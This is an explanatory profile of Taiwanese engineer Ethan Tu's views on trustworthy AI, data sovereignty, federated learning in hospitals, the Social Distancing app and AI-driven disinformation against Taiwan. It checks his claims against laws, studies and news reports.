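# Ethan Tu's public views on trustworthy AI, democracy and data sovereignty

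## Who is Ethan Tu, and who does he fear will control AI?

Ethan Tu (杜奕瑾) is a Taiwanese software engineer who founded Taiwan AI Labs, a non-profit AI research institute in Taipei. Most people in Taiwan know him for PTT, the non-commercial bulletin board that he and fellow students at National Taiwan University started in 1995 and that grew into the island's largest online forum. He later worked on AI at Microsoft and returned to Taiwan in 2017. Since then, he has argued in talks and interviews that AI should not belong to a few large companies or to authoritarian states, that data should stay with its owners, and that Taiwan can show how to do this.

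A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, runs on such models. The text a model learns from is its training data. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called the model weights, until its output fits the training data. The weights then hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without seeing the training data. Data sovereignty is the power of a person, an institution or a country to decide where its data stays, who may use it and for what purpose.

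A story Tu told in a radio interview in early 2023 illustrates the last of these terms. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *ChatGPT使用者破億!「生成式AI」是什麼?* (2023) contains the full interview. Tu's lab had trained a model on a voice actor's recordings. When the actor heard a voice very like his own say things he had never said, he withdrew from the research and asked the lab to destroy all the data. A news presenter at the magazine CommonWealth also let the lab copy her voice. She found the copy convenient because it read her scripts for her, and she kept control of it. Tu said a recognisable copy takes only a few minutes of recording.

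### From Microsoft to Taiwan AI Labs

Tu worked on cancer detection and human genetics at the US National Institutes of Health before spending 11 years at Microsoft, according to a speaker biography from PTS, Taiwan's public broadcaster. PTS describes him as Microsoft's director of AI research and development for the Asia-Pacific region and a key figure behind Cortana, the company's digital personal assistant. National Taiwan Normal University gives his title as Principal Development Manager, which may be the internal name for the same job.

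OpenAI created ChatGPT, although the blurb for *Big Tech vs Big Gov*, a Taiwanology podcast episode with Tu, says his Cortana team later became the team that created it. Tu said on the radio only that his team had tried something similar: they trained a model on whatever text they could find online, let it generate replies, watched how users reacted and trained it further on the reactions. They had far less data and computing power than OpenAI later did, and much simpler models. But they were convinced that conversation would be the next way for people to operate machines, a view Microsoft announced in 2016.

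Tu left for Taipei the following year. Taiwan Today's *Plans for Taiwan AI Labs unveiled* (April 2017) described the new institute as privately funded, with the chip designer MediaTek among its backers. The AI researcher Andrew Ng later wrote in *Andrew Visits Taiwan AI Labs* that it had both government and private funding. Tu presents the non-profit lab as an alternative to both state and corporate AI, but it has never been wholly separate from either.

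### Tay

When Tu talks about his Microsoft years, he returns to the failure of the chatbot Tay. He says the company's conversational AI had two branches. Cortana was an assistant and had to be right, while a chatbot was more like a friend for idle talk, and nobody would much mind if it made mistakes. Microsoft already had a successful chatbot in China, Xiaoice. Tay was its English counterpart, and Tu counts it among his own team's projects. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a university case study, says Tay was designed to imitate the speech of a stereotypical millennial woman and grow smarter by talking with users on Twitter. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016.

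Tu said in 2023 that a system that learns from what people write online learns both the good and the bad, and that his team had not paid attention to this while developing Tay. Tay picked up hatred, prejudice and racism. According to Tu, nobody knew whether responsibility for its speech lay with the people who trained the algorithm, with Microsoft, or perhaps with nobody in particular, since a virtual character was only replying to users. The team therefore withdrew Tay after about a day and decided not to put it back online until they had thought through the legal questions.

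Microsoft gave a different account. Two days after the launch, its head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says the company shut the service down 16 hours after launch and blamed trolls who had "attacked" it. In his post, Lee also took full responsibility for not having seen the attack coming.

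The two accounts agree on the timing and on what went wrong with the tweets, but differ on the cause. Microsoft blamed hostile users who had found a hole in the product's defences and proposed to strengthen those defences, while Tu saw the problem as a gap in the law. Others were raising his question too. Four days after the launch, *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) asked who is responsible when a machine learns to be evil, and four years later a law journal's post, *Liability With Regard to Artificial Intelligence* (2020), still used Tay as its opening example. Tu's claim that legal doubt led to the withdrawal is harder to accept. It rests on his memory seven years later, and a company whose chatbot is posting racist messages under its name has enough reason to switch it off even if the law is clear.

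Tu thought ChatGPT still had the problem. He said its developers had taught it to be cautious near legal and moral limits, and that it seemed learned and courteous. But it could still cite authorities for false claims, and he worried that its courteous tone would make its errors more persuasive and harder to catch.

### "Big Government" and "Big Tech"

Tay left open who should answer for an AI system. Tu's larger argument is about who will own the systems in the first place. He set it out most fully in the 2023 interview, and it goes roughly like this:

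1. AI is becoming a "superpower" within technology, and whoever has it will lead in every field.
2. Having it depends on large amounts of data, large amounts of computing power and large models.
3. Two kinds of organisation are likely to hold all of these. One is "Big Government", by which he mainly means authoritarian states, and it acts on national interest. The other is "Big Tech", the multinational technology companies, and it acts for profit.
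4. Development along either path runs into people's privacy and human rights.
5. So somebody should build AI that starts from those rights, with methods that outsiders can check.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Tu explains through secondary use, where someone collects data for one purpose and then uses it for another. In his example, people joined Facebook to make friends and found that the company used their data to sell advertising. A hospital that hands over its records cannot know what the recipient will do with them later. Central collection also means that one successful break-in exposes everybody. These risks exist even if the data was collected with good intentions, which makes the argument stronger than a complaint about greedy companies or repressive states.

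His fear is also broader than the labels suggest. When he came back to Taiwan, Tu recalled, people were debating whether medical data should go to the state, presumably a democratic one, or to a Google data centre. He wanted neither. His answer was to leave the records in the hospitals and send the algorithm to them, an approach called federated learning. He said social media elsewhere had grown up around profit, while PTT had tried to be fair and open, and he thought AI could have a similar alternative.

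The third step looks weaker because the argument tends to equate holding the most powerful models with controlling all useful AI. In an interview from late 2025 or early 2026, Taiwan Frontlines' *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, Tu said that Taiwan and China do well in small and open-source models, while the United States still leads in closed models that work across many domains. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a bank or a hospital can run and adapt it without belonging to either camp. Tu's worry about concentration has more force when it comes to who can afford to train the next large model, which open weights do not settle.

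In 2023 Tu presented the choice between state and corporate AI as his reason for founding the lab, but reports from the time have a different emphasis. In April 2017 he talked about Taiwan's hardware experience, its growing software skills and a central role for the island in the global AI sector. In October 2018, in Taiwan News' *AI is key to shackles of business* (2018), he saw the trade war between the United States and China as an opening for Taiwanese engineers. The ethical theme appears in an April 2019 essay from ITRI (2019), Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, where Tu calls for human-centric AI (以人為本) that starts from the needs of the people nearby and does not infringe their privacy. The essay doesn't mention Big Government or Big Tech, and the reason it gives for his return is that AI would transform industry as the internet had. His 2023 account of his motives is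 tidier than the one he gave at the time, though short news reports leave a lot out and he may well have held the fuller view in 2017.

By 2025 he was emphasizing inspection more. In TaiwanPlus' *When AI Sings*, he said AI has to be "verifiable, traceable, and auditable before you use it" and humans "will be the boss of AI". In the Taiwan Frontlines interview he sounded almost conciliatory towards the large American companies, saying hospitals and banks could use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini and train in-house models to work alongside them. But he complained that the big platforms often "just don't bother with Taiwan's regulation".

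### Do companies that use ChatGPT work for it for free?

He was blunter in December 2026, when he met Spanish-language journalists in Taipei. He said that when people use services such as ChatGPT or Bing, all their data passes to the AI companies. According to La Razón's *Taiwán fabrica el 100 % de los chips avanzados* (2026), he warned businesses that the AI learns their customer data, trade secrets and know-how, and that in the end they "only work for free for the AI".

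A question to ChatGPT does travel to the provider's servers, because the model runs there. Taiwan's government also takes this risk seriously. Its guidelines forbid officials to give confidential government information to generative AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*.

Whether the AI then learns from the data depends on the account. Under the policies OpenAI set in 2023, it may train on conversations from personal accounts, free or paid, unless the user switches this off. It promised not to train on data from business accounts, or on data that developers send through its programming interface, unless the customer agrees. So Tu's warning fits an employee who pastes a customer list into a personal account, but under those terms it is wrong about a firm with a business contract. The profit motive even weakens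 his argument here, since companies will pay OpenAI for confidentiality.

But the firm is paying for a promise it cannot check, because it cannot inspect the provider's servers. A provider that doesn't train on the firm's data may still store it. In 2025 a US court in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order covered many developers' data as well as consumers'. Providers can also change their terms. In the same year Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began to train on consumers' chats unless they opted out. Tu therefore has a good case on custody, though his line about working for free overstates it.

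### Does all data in China belong to the state?

Tu told the same journalists that under Chinese law all data belongs to the state and all models' answers must follow the Party's guidelines. His claim about ownership is legally wrong. China's Data Security Law of 2021 commits the state to protecting individuals' and organisations' rights and interests in data. The Personal Information Protection Law of the same year gives people rights to see, correct and delete the information companies hold about them.

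The Chinese state does have access to the data. The Data Security Law obliges organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies seek data for national security or criminal investigations, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. A company has little prospect of refusing. Whether the state owns the data or can only obtain it may make little practical difference to a foreign user, but Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, put the point more carefully. Tang said of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that its parent company entirely controls the storage and later use of data from its app and web service, and that the Chinese government can substantively control the product.

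Tu's claim about answers holds up much better. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard that details these requirements for developers, a model must, among other things, refuse at least 95 per cent of a test set of questions it should not answer. "Core socialist values" is the Party's own formula, though the rules do not explicitly mention the Party's guidelines. In *中共對外宣傳戰新利器*, an article in a magazine of Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, 劉 (2025) traces the demand to Mao-era propaganda theory, under which media and public speech must obey the Party unconditionally.

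"All models" is too broad, however. The 2023 rules cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt systems that companies or research institutes develop but don't offer to that public. Control is also less rigid than Tu's sentence implies. *Red Open Source* (Tomek, 2025), a master's thesis comparing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a flexible, improvised style of regulation meant to sustain both innovation and political control.

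In practice, one half of Tu's claim can also hold without the other. Tang's warning about DeepSeek concerned its app and web versions. A hospital in Taipei that downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own machines need not send any patient data to China, whatever Chinese law requires. But the model still comes from developers who must follow Chinese rules about what a model may output.

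## What does he mean by trustworthy AI, and does federated learning deliver it?

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its records, but it still has to decide whether to believe the model. Tu uses "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" for both concerns. In the 2023 radio interview, which Taiwan FactCheck Center transcribed, he said AI algorithms should be transparent, traceable, explainable, verifiable and auditable. He did not define the five words. For a system that reads chest X-rays, they would plausibly require something like this:

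- Transparent: the developer discloses what the system is for, how it works and what data it learned from.
- Traceable: after a wrong answer, the hospital can find out which version of the model gave it, and which training run produced that version.
- Explainable: a doctor can learn why the system flagged this particular scan.
- Verifiable: outsiders can test the developer's accuracy claims on scans the developer has never seen.
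- Auditable: an inspector can get at the code, logs and test results and check that the developer did what it promised.

"Explainable" is the hardest of these to define. The Taiwanese law professor 黃, in *AI 可解釋性的法學意義及其實踐*, distinguishes explanations people can understand from technical transparency about how a model works. 黃 argues that technical transparency may mean little to the person affected and may expose trade secrets. 黃 says the law should instead require an outline of the training data, the factors that mattered most, the model's performance and how it decided for similar people. On that view, publishing all of a model's weights would not explain its decision to a patient.

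Tu's criteria for trustworthy AI have changed little. In AI Taiwan's *"Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance" encourages AI advancement while protecting privacy rights*, a statement from January 2021, he wanted AI to be "traceable, understandable, verifiable, and trustworthy". His December 2026 list in La Razón is responsible, explainable, traceable, verifiable and auditable. Since 2023 he has dropped "transparent" and added "responsible", which names the goal more than it adds a test. The AI systems have changed much more. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model wrote one sentence and not another, so "explainable" is now a much harder standard to meet than it was for a program that marks shadows on a lung.

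The list is also mostly about access. A badly inaccurate model could pass all five tests if its developer documented it honestly. Tang has described a broader set of tests for Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center that also covers fairness, accuracy, safety and resistance to attack. Tu would probably reply that people find bad models by inspecting them. He said in 2023 that open verification should show that an algorithm is free of bias before it reaches the market.

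### How federated learning works

Tu offers two techniques for meeting his tests, federated learning and federated verification. He explains federated learning with a comparison that came out of a conversation with Yang Pan-chyr (楊泮池), a former president of National Taiwan University, about a clinical trials network. A good doctor trains by going round different hospitals and gaining experience from different patients and equipment, rather than by having every patient in the country sent to one hospital. Tu thinks an AI model can learn the same way.

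Liu, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Experiments of Federated Learning for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Images*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

1. A central server chooses the task and sends the same starting model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records, which changes the copy's weights.
3. The hospitals send the changed weights back. The records stay where they are.
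4. The server combines the weights into a new shared model, sends that out, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

For the combining step, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, point to Federated Averaging as arguably the most established method. Its rule for each weight is

w = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k is the value that hospital k returns, n_k is the number of scans it trained on, and n is the total number of scans at all the hospitals. Suppose that three hospitals with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 scans return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight. The new shared value is then

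0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44

A plain average would give about 0.37. The rule counts every scan equally, so the largest hospital has six times the weight of the smallest. The model is therefore more like a doctor who is copied, sent to every hospital at once and merged back into one person than like a single travelling doctor.

The blended model might be worse than a model trained on all the data in one place. Liu and colleagues tested this by training four kinds of model both ways, using 13,703 public training images and five simulated hospitals on a single computer. Federated training lowered accuracy on the test images by at most about two percentage points, and one model was marginally more accurate with it. Real hospitals are a harder case because their scanners and patients differ.

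Flores and colleagues tried federated learning in real hospitals. In 2020, 20 institutions used it to train a model called EXAM on 16,148 cases to predict how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need. On a standard measure of how well a model separates sicker patients from less sick ones, EXAM did 16 per cent better than models trained at a single site when tested on that site's own patients, and 38 per cent better when tested on patients from all the sites.

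But federated learning doesn't benefit all hospitals equally. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) studied 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals and found that the substantial gains went mainly to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients in the data. Tu's partners are mostly large. He told Taiwan Frontlines that 92 per cent of Taiwan's medical centres, its top tier of hospitals, had worked together on a common data model. Those hospitals may have less to gain for themselves than the small ones outside the group.

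### Federated verification

Federated verification applies the same arrangement to testing. A developer sends a finished model to several hospitals. Each hospital runs it on cases with known diagnoses and returns only the scores.

Taiwan's government has taken up the idea because, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Accelerating the Commercialization of Smart Healthcare Products in Taiwan*, many medical models are trained on a few hundred to several thousand samples and then lose accuracy in real clinics. Since mid-2024 the ministry has funded five hospitals to set up centres that test developers' models on larger and more varied data. Developers can test a model on data from several hospitals without accessing the documents themselves (Taipei Times, 2025). In January 2026 the ministry announced an international centre that will also work on certification and verification systems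 for use abroad (Taipei Times, 2026).

This part of Tu's programme most directly meets one of his own tests, since it lets someone other than the developer check the developer's numbers. But it doesn't fully match his slogan that data stays put. The ministry recommends the federated method for images and laboratory results, but prefers to centralise clinical notes because they vary too much. When a model fails, the testing centre also gives the developer a selection of de-identified patient data to help improve it.

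The centres also need to report scores for each hospital separately. Suppose that, in the averaging example, a model reads 95 per cent of scans correctly at the two larger hospitals and 60 per cent at the smallest. Its overall accuracy would still be 91.5 per cent, which would hide the poor result at the smallest hospital.

### The chest X-ray model

Tu's main medical example is a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. He says his lab trained it during the pandemic on images held at separate hospitals. Taipei Medical University Hospital's *Taiwan AI Labs攜手北醫附醫 率先啟用「AI 胸腔 X光新冠肺炎篩檢」* announced that the hospital would be the first to use the system routinely. Staff would upload an X-ray, and the system would mark signs of pneumonia and give a confidence value. Laboratory confirmation took two to three days, and testing 1,000 suspected patients would cost about NT$3 million. The hospital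 hoped to save much of that by using the system to identify uninfected people.

Neither this announcement nor the English version from Taipei Medical University (2021) mentions federated training. Short press releases often omit how a model was trained, so Tu's account may well be right, but his word is the only evidence for it.

Taiwan's Food and Drug Administration approved the system on 27 May 2021 as a special case, according to AI Taiwan's *CORONAVIRUS/Taiwan approves AI-based detection system for COVID-19* (2021). A startup that Tu owned had developed it with several medical institutions. Lee Chien-chang (李建璋), an emergency physician who later designed the health ministry's validation scheme, said it was 80 per cent accurate in clinical trials. Med-Tech News reported that it was 89 per cent accurate at spotting features of COVID-19 two to five days before an official diagnosis, and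 that four medical centres had adopted it.

These two figures may not measure the same thing, and neither is very informative. If 5 patients in 100 have the disease, a system that clears everybody is 95 per cent accurate. A hospital that wants to rule out infection needs to know what share of infected patients the system misses, and neither source gives that. Overall accuracy can be much higher than accuracy on infected patients. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the best federated model correctly classified 91 per cent of all test images but only 66 per cent of the COVID-19 images.

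In 2023 Tu called his system the world's first chest X-ray model with emergency approval from Taiwan's regulator. Read literally, this means only that no other chest X-ray model had received that approval. It would be doubtful as a claim about federated learning, because Tu's lab was early but several other groups were doing similar work. In July 2020, Liu and colleagues also said they were the first to propose federated learning for COVID-19 data. The EXAM team, which included researchers from National Taiwan University and Taipei's Tri-Service General Hospital, began recruiting sites that June and released its model by the end of October. *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT*, published in March 2021, describes a model trained across three Hong Kong hospitals and tested on patients from mainland China and Germany.

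UDN's *打造可信任的聯邦式AI平台 讓智慧醫療從高雄走向世界* (2025) reports a later speech in which Tu gave a larger number, 161 federated models across Taiwanese hospitals, and said real clinical use was proving them daily. That count shows activity but is little evidence of the models' quality.

### The Social Distancing app

Tu's other pandemic example is the Taiwan Social Distancing app, which warned people who had been near someone with COVID-19. He presents it alongside federated learning. The app does not train a model, but both approaches keep personal data with its owner.

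*Social Distancing 2.0 with Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing to Avoid a Second Wave* (Ho, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which Tu co-wrote, explains the design. Each phone broadcasts a random identifier over Bluetooth, replaces it every 15 minutes, and stores the identifiers it receives from nearby phones. A user who tests positive can upload scrambled versions of the identifiers their phone has sent, with a code from the health authority to prevent false reports. Every four hours, the other phones download the list of infected users' identifiers and look for matches. Because each phone does its own matching, no central database shows who met whom.

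Tu says phones kept the contacts for 14 days. The 2020 design kept them for 28, but the released app sent alerts about the previous 14 days, according to Taiwan CDC's *Taiwan Social Distancing app available for download* (2021). At the launch, Taipei Times (2021) said users didn't need to register or upload personal information, while Taiwan News said the app would collect personal data for the government. The paper suggests the conflicting reports may have arisen because an infected user gives the health authority basic contact details before uploading anything.

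Tu also called the app a world first for its decentralised analysis across devices, which is hard to reconcile with his own paper. In it, Ho and colleagues say they designed their method after studying existing ones, including a decentralised protocol from the Swiss university EPFL, a system from Google and Apple, and Singapore's BlueTrace. By November 2020, *An Empirical Evaluation of Bluetooth-based Decentralized Contact Tracing in Crowds* (2020) had described the basic procedure as one that many apps shared.

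The lab had finished the app in April 2020, but the authorities did not release it until 14 May 2021. The National Immigration Agency's *Social Distancing App helps with the coronavirus prevention* attributes the delay to privacy concerns, whereas Yen (2020) reported that officials said the outbreak had eased. Both may be true. Downloads passed 800,000 around the launch, according to OCAC News, and had reached about 6 million by April 2022, equal to roughly a quarter of Taiwan's population (Taipei Times, 2022).

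Ho and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which each infected person would otherwise infect six others. Even with rapid testing and isolation, contact tracing alone failed to stop the spread when 90 per cent of people used the app. Half the population had to use an app that also warned them when they stood too close to someone before each infected person infected fewer than one other on average. Actual downloads reached about half that level, and not everyone who downloads an app keeps it switched on.

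The upload figures look worse. A news report copied into the forum thread *Taiwan launches social distancing app* says that only 29 users had uploaded their data after testing positive, when Taiwan had recorded more than 5,000 cases since mid-May 2021. The same report gives 8 million downloads, which doesn't fit the later figure of 6 million, so its upload figure may be unreliable too. But if 29 is even roughly right, the app can have warned very few people by then. Making uploads voluntary protected patients' privacy, but it also allowed nearly all of them not to upload.

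### Are model weights free of privacy problems?

Tu said in 2023 that the model weights sent back from a hospital raise no privacy problem. That is wrong as stated. He compared the model to a doctor who has worked in many hospitals, but such a doctor remembers some of the patients, which suggests that the weights can also retain information about them.

Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that someone who sees a training update can sometimes reconstruct the data behind it. Roughly, the attacker guesses an image, works out what update it would have caused, and adjusts the guess until the two updates match. This is harder when a hospital trains on many images before it sends an update. Flores and colleagues acknowledged the same risk for EXAM. As a partial defence, they tried sending only the largest 25 per cent of the weight updates, and the model performed about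 as well.

*Harmonia*, the open-source federated learning software from Tu's Taiwan AI Labs, came with modules for differential privacy, a technique for limiting what a model reveals about any one person. Their inclusion suggests that Tu's engineers also thought model weights could reveal personal information.

He would have a better argument if he claimed only that federated learning makes privacy much less of a problem. In the same interview he said that hospitals anonymise the data before training, so a reconstructed scan would not normally carry a name. An attacker also needs access to the updates and some skill, whereas a thief who breaks into a central database gets everything at once.

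Secure aggregation is one of two standard remedies. Each hospital hides its update by adding a random number, and these random numbers cancel out in the total. In the averaging example, the three hospitals contribute 0.02, 0.12 and 0.30. If they agree to add 7, −2 and −5, the server receives 7.02, −1.88 and −4.70. None of these is useful alone, but they still add up to 0.44. This requires extra communication and makes the process more fragile, because the random numbers no longer cancel if one hospital drops out and the others cannot compensate. The finished model may also still reveal private information.

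Differential privacy deals with that by adding noise during training. The guarantee, in its simplest form, is that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

where M is the training procedure. With ε = 0.1, one patient's presence can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, so the result reveals very little about that patient. A smaller ε means more noise, and Yeh, Tseng and colleagues, in *Auditable Homomorphic-Based Decentralized Collaborative AI With Attribute-Based Differential Privacy*, warn that the technique may significantly worsen a model's performance. In a diagnostic model, that could mean missed diseases.

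Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) treats trustworthy federated learning as unfinished. The Lamarr Institute's *Little Is Enough* (2026) presents a method in which hospitals share their models' predicted labels instead of the weights, and reports that this maintains diagnostic performance. In Taiwan, National Sun Yat-sen University has combined federated learning with cryptographic protection, but its *How Hospitals Can Use AI Without Exposing Patient Data* notes that fitting such methods into existing hospital systems is far more complex than the theory.

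Protecting privacy can also conflict with Tu's other tests. Harmonia keeps the shared model and the hospitals' local models in repositories that record every change, so an inspector can trace what each hospital contributed. But anyone who gets into the repositories can also see the updates that an attacker would want. Secure aggregation would hide those updates, but then the inspector could no longer tell which hospital had sent faulty weights. Liu and colleagues assume that the hospitals are honest and their data true.

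### What keeping the data at home cannot do

Federated learning determines where data sits and who controls it. Hospitals can refuse to join a project or leave it later. This control is valuable, but it covers only part of what Tu means by trustworthy.

Federated learning doesn't make a model easier to explain, since averaged weights are as hard to interpret as any others. It can make a model somewhat fairer. Flores and colleagues think EXAM worked well across sites partly because patients who are rare in one hospital are common in another. But weighting the average by number of scans gives a small rural hospital little influence, and if doctors everywhere underdiagnose the same group, the shared model will learn to underdiagnose it too.

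Federated learning also doesn't make a model truthful. In his 2025 speech Tu promoted FedGPT, a language model that hospitals can train and run on their own premises. He contrasted it with chatbots that gossip, and said hospitals needed a GPT that was careful in word and deed (謹言慎行). Running the model inside the hospital can't stop it from inventing a drug dose, so the hospital also needs to test what the model writes.

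## How does he think AI can harm an open society, and how would he defend one?

When Tu discusses the danger AI poses to public debate, he uses the forum he built as his reference point. Nobody checks a forum post before thousands of people read it, the way a hospital can check a model's output before a doctor relies on it. Readers often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote the post.

### PTT and equality of voice

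PTT grew out of a dispute over nicknames on National Taiwan University's official bulletin board. In an August 2022 radio interview transcribed by Taiwan FactCheck Center, Tu said he had helped run the board. Some students had used its nickname feature to arrange one-night stands, and the university asked the student administrators to remove it. Tu and his friends found such control too restrictive and set up their own boards.

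He draws from PTT the principle of "equality of voice" (聲量平權), which holds that everybody's opinion should carry the same weight and nobody should be able to buy a louder voice. PTT sells no advertising. Users elect the moderator of each board and can vote them out. The administrators split their duties, so whoever manages accounts has no say over the boards. No algorithm ranks posts for individual readers, so everyone who opens a board sees the same thing.

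Tang credits the forum PTT with Taiwan's early response to COVID-19, because the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang's warning about seven SARS cases appeared there at the end of 2019 and Taiwan took decisive action the next day.

But PTT's rules give every account equal weight, and one person can hold many accounts. Tu says public relations firms sell "word-of-mouth marketing" on PTT, planting stories on its gossip board and then getting their own media contacts to report them.

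### What became of PTT.ai?

In April 2018 Tu's lab announced a plan to rebuild PTT. PTT's moderators were elected, but its data sat on a central server that somebody had to control. TechNode (2018) reported that PTT.ai would move the forum onto a distributed ledger, a shared record kept by many computers, so that no single operator would control it. Users would own their accounts and personal data. BiiLabs, a blockchain startup working with the lab, promised in a press release reprinted by BlockTempo that anybody who wanted to could "be PTT".

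The plan also included a new currency. Writers would set a price for their posts, readers would buy coins to read them, and a small deduction from each interaction would reward the people who kept the system running.

PTT.ai seems not to have progressed beyond early software and design notes. The *PTT.ai Improvement Proposals* are 12 short documents on topics such as how a computer joins the network and synchronises its data. In the 2022 interview, Tu talked at length about PTT, describing it as a bulletin board that people reach through its old text interface, the web or an app, but he never mentioned PTT.ai.

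It is unclear why the network stalled. Roberts (2026) noted in *A crypto social media network's failure raises an awkward question* that other decentralised networks have struggled too. The coin also fits badly with equality of voice, since paying people for posts gives them a reason to open more accounts and fill them with whatever sells.

### Fluent errors and endless rewording

Tu worries about ChatGPT's errors as well as its courteous tone. Developers train a chatbot to follow rules, which removes many of its crude mistakes, but readers are less likely to notice the errors that get past those rules. 張 and 張 quote him to this effect in *ChatGPT恐成最大假訊息製造源*. At a March 2023 forum covered by Taiwan FactCheck Center, he said ChatGPT talks nonsense with a straight face.

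Deliberate falsehood is harder to deal with. People who study scams and propaganda have often counted words, because a hundred accounts that post the same sentence stand out. A language model can phrase one idea in a hundred ways, so counting words fails to link the posts. For example, "Washington only wants to sell us weapons" and "the arms dealers need a customer" have no important word in common. In the 2023 interview from Taiwan FactCheck Center, Tu proposed using AI that compares meanings. He expected computer viruses to similarly rewrite themselves as they spread.

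He also said any detector can help forgers make better fakes. A forger runs fakes through the detector, sees which ones pass and adjusts the generator until most do. From this Tu concluded that the future may be an age of AI against AI.

That's plausible for a detector that looks only at the content and that the forger can use freely, but investigators have other evidence. At a 2024 workshop reported by Taiwan FactCheck Center, the fact-checker 李志德 described a recording in which Lai Ching-te, now Taiwan's president, seemed to criticise his predecessor. A detection tool found no obvious edits and a close match to Lai's voice. 李's team traced the recording to an account on a Chinese platform that had posted falsehoods before, and noticed that the speaker never paused for breath. Investigators will still be able to use a recording's origin as evidence when better generators add realistic breathing.

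### Does the language of the question decide the answer?

A model can also mislead people even when nobody is trying to forge anything. Tu told the Spanish-language journalists in December 2026 that a language model gives the American view if asked in English and the Chinese view if asked in Chinese. According to La Razón, he gave the example of a Chinese model that gives no answer about Tiananmen, agrees that China is a peaceful country, and describes Taiwan as an island with many problems that constantly challenges stability. He added that answers differ between the traditional characters used in Taiwan and the simplified ones used in mainland China.

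Most of these examples are about who built the model. Tu half acknowledged this when he added that the results depend on the team that trained it. Researchers can separate the effect of the builder from the effect of the language by putting the same questions to Chinese and American models in both languages.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in simplified Chinese and in English. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models also withheld more than the American ones in English, so a user can't escape Chinese censorship just by switching language. Chinese rules on AI output encourage this censorship. The models tested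 were older, and current ones may refuse more or less often.

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe about 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, and measured how favourable each description was. The tone of a model's descriptions changed with the language it used. Models from different regions also differed when they answered in the same language.

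Tu is therefore right that a Taiwanese user may get a different picture by asking in Chinese, but his slogan overstates the role of language. He also said that ChatGPT offers almost no information that would harm the United States, whereas Chinese models do criticise the country. Pan and Xu asked only about Chinese politics, so their results don't test this claim. It is hard to believe as stated, because ChatGPT will readily set out the case against the Iraq war.

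### Cognitive warfare

At the same meeting, Tu called cognitive warfare the biggest problem Taiwan faces. The term covers organised attempts, usually by a hostile state, to change what a population believes and how it acts. Others in Taiwan share his alarm. Newtalk (2026) reported that scholars at an August forum described Chinese campaigns that combine military intimidation, economic pressure and generative AI to wear down trust within Taiwan.

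Tu told Taiwan Frontlines that fake accounts used to be easy to spot because they had no picture or history. Since generative AI arrived, they now have profiles and timelines and can reply. He said ordinary users now struggle to recognise them, but software that tracks their activity can still detect them.

He expects manipulation to come before any military attack, as he says it did in Ukraine. He says it is used to discredit the government, create a pretext, and discourage allies. Beijing could create a pretext, for instance, by drawing Taiwanese people into Chinese citizenship and then claiming to protect them, and he named the island of Kinmen as a likely place for this. To discourage allies, he says, accounts posing as Taiwanese argue that American weapons or Japanese statements of support will bring war.

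Tu has said since 2022 that such campaigns can serve as an early warning. But his lab follows thousands of events a day, and hostile messages about Taiwan are constant, so a warning would be useful only if the messages before an attack differed from those of an ordinary week. Two wars that followed propaganda can't show how often similar propaganda appears without a war following.

### How much effect do the campaigns have?

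Jason Hsu, one of the Taiwan Frontlines hosts, asked Tu for cases in which bots or synthetic media had measurably changed behaviour. Tu described a rumour early in the pandemic that Taiwan was running out of toilet paper, which later appeared in Japan, Australia and the United States. The rumour spread more than two years before ChatGPT existed, and Tu did not estimate how much coordinated accounts had added to a rumour that frightened people would pass on anyway.

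There is much better evidence that the campaigns exist. Before Taiwan's January 2024 elections, Tu's lab found groups of accounts that changed their message when Chinese state media did (Taipei Times, 2023). The American firm Graphika separately identified more than 800 Facebook profiles behind one persona, according to Taipei Times. ASPI's *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars* described at least two networks from China. TaiwanPlus' *How Authoritarian Countries Target Democracies Like Taiwan Online* reported that Taiwan identified 45,000 fake accounts and more than 2.3 million pieces of disinformation in 2025. These counts don't measure whether anyone believed the disinformation.

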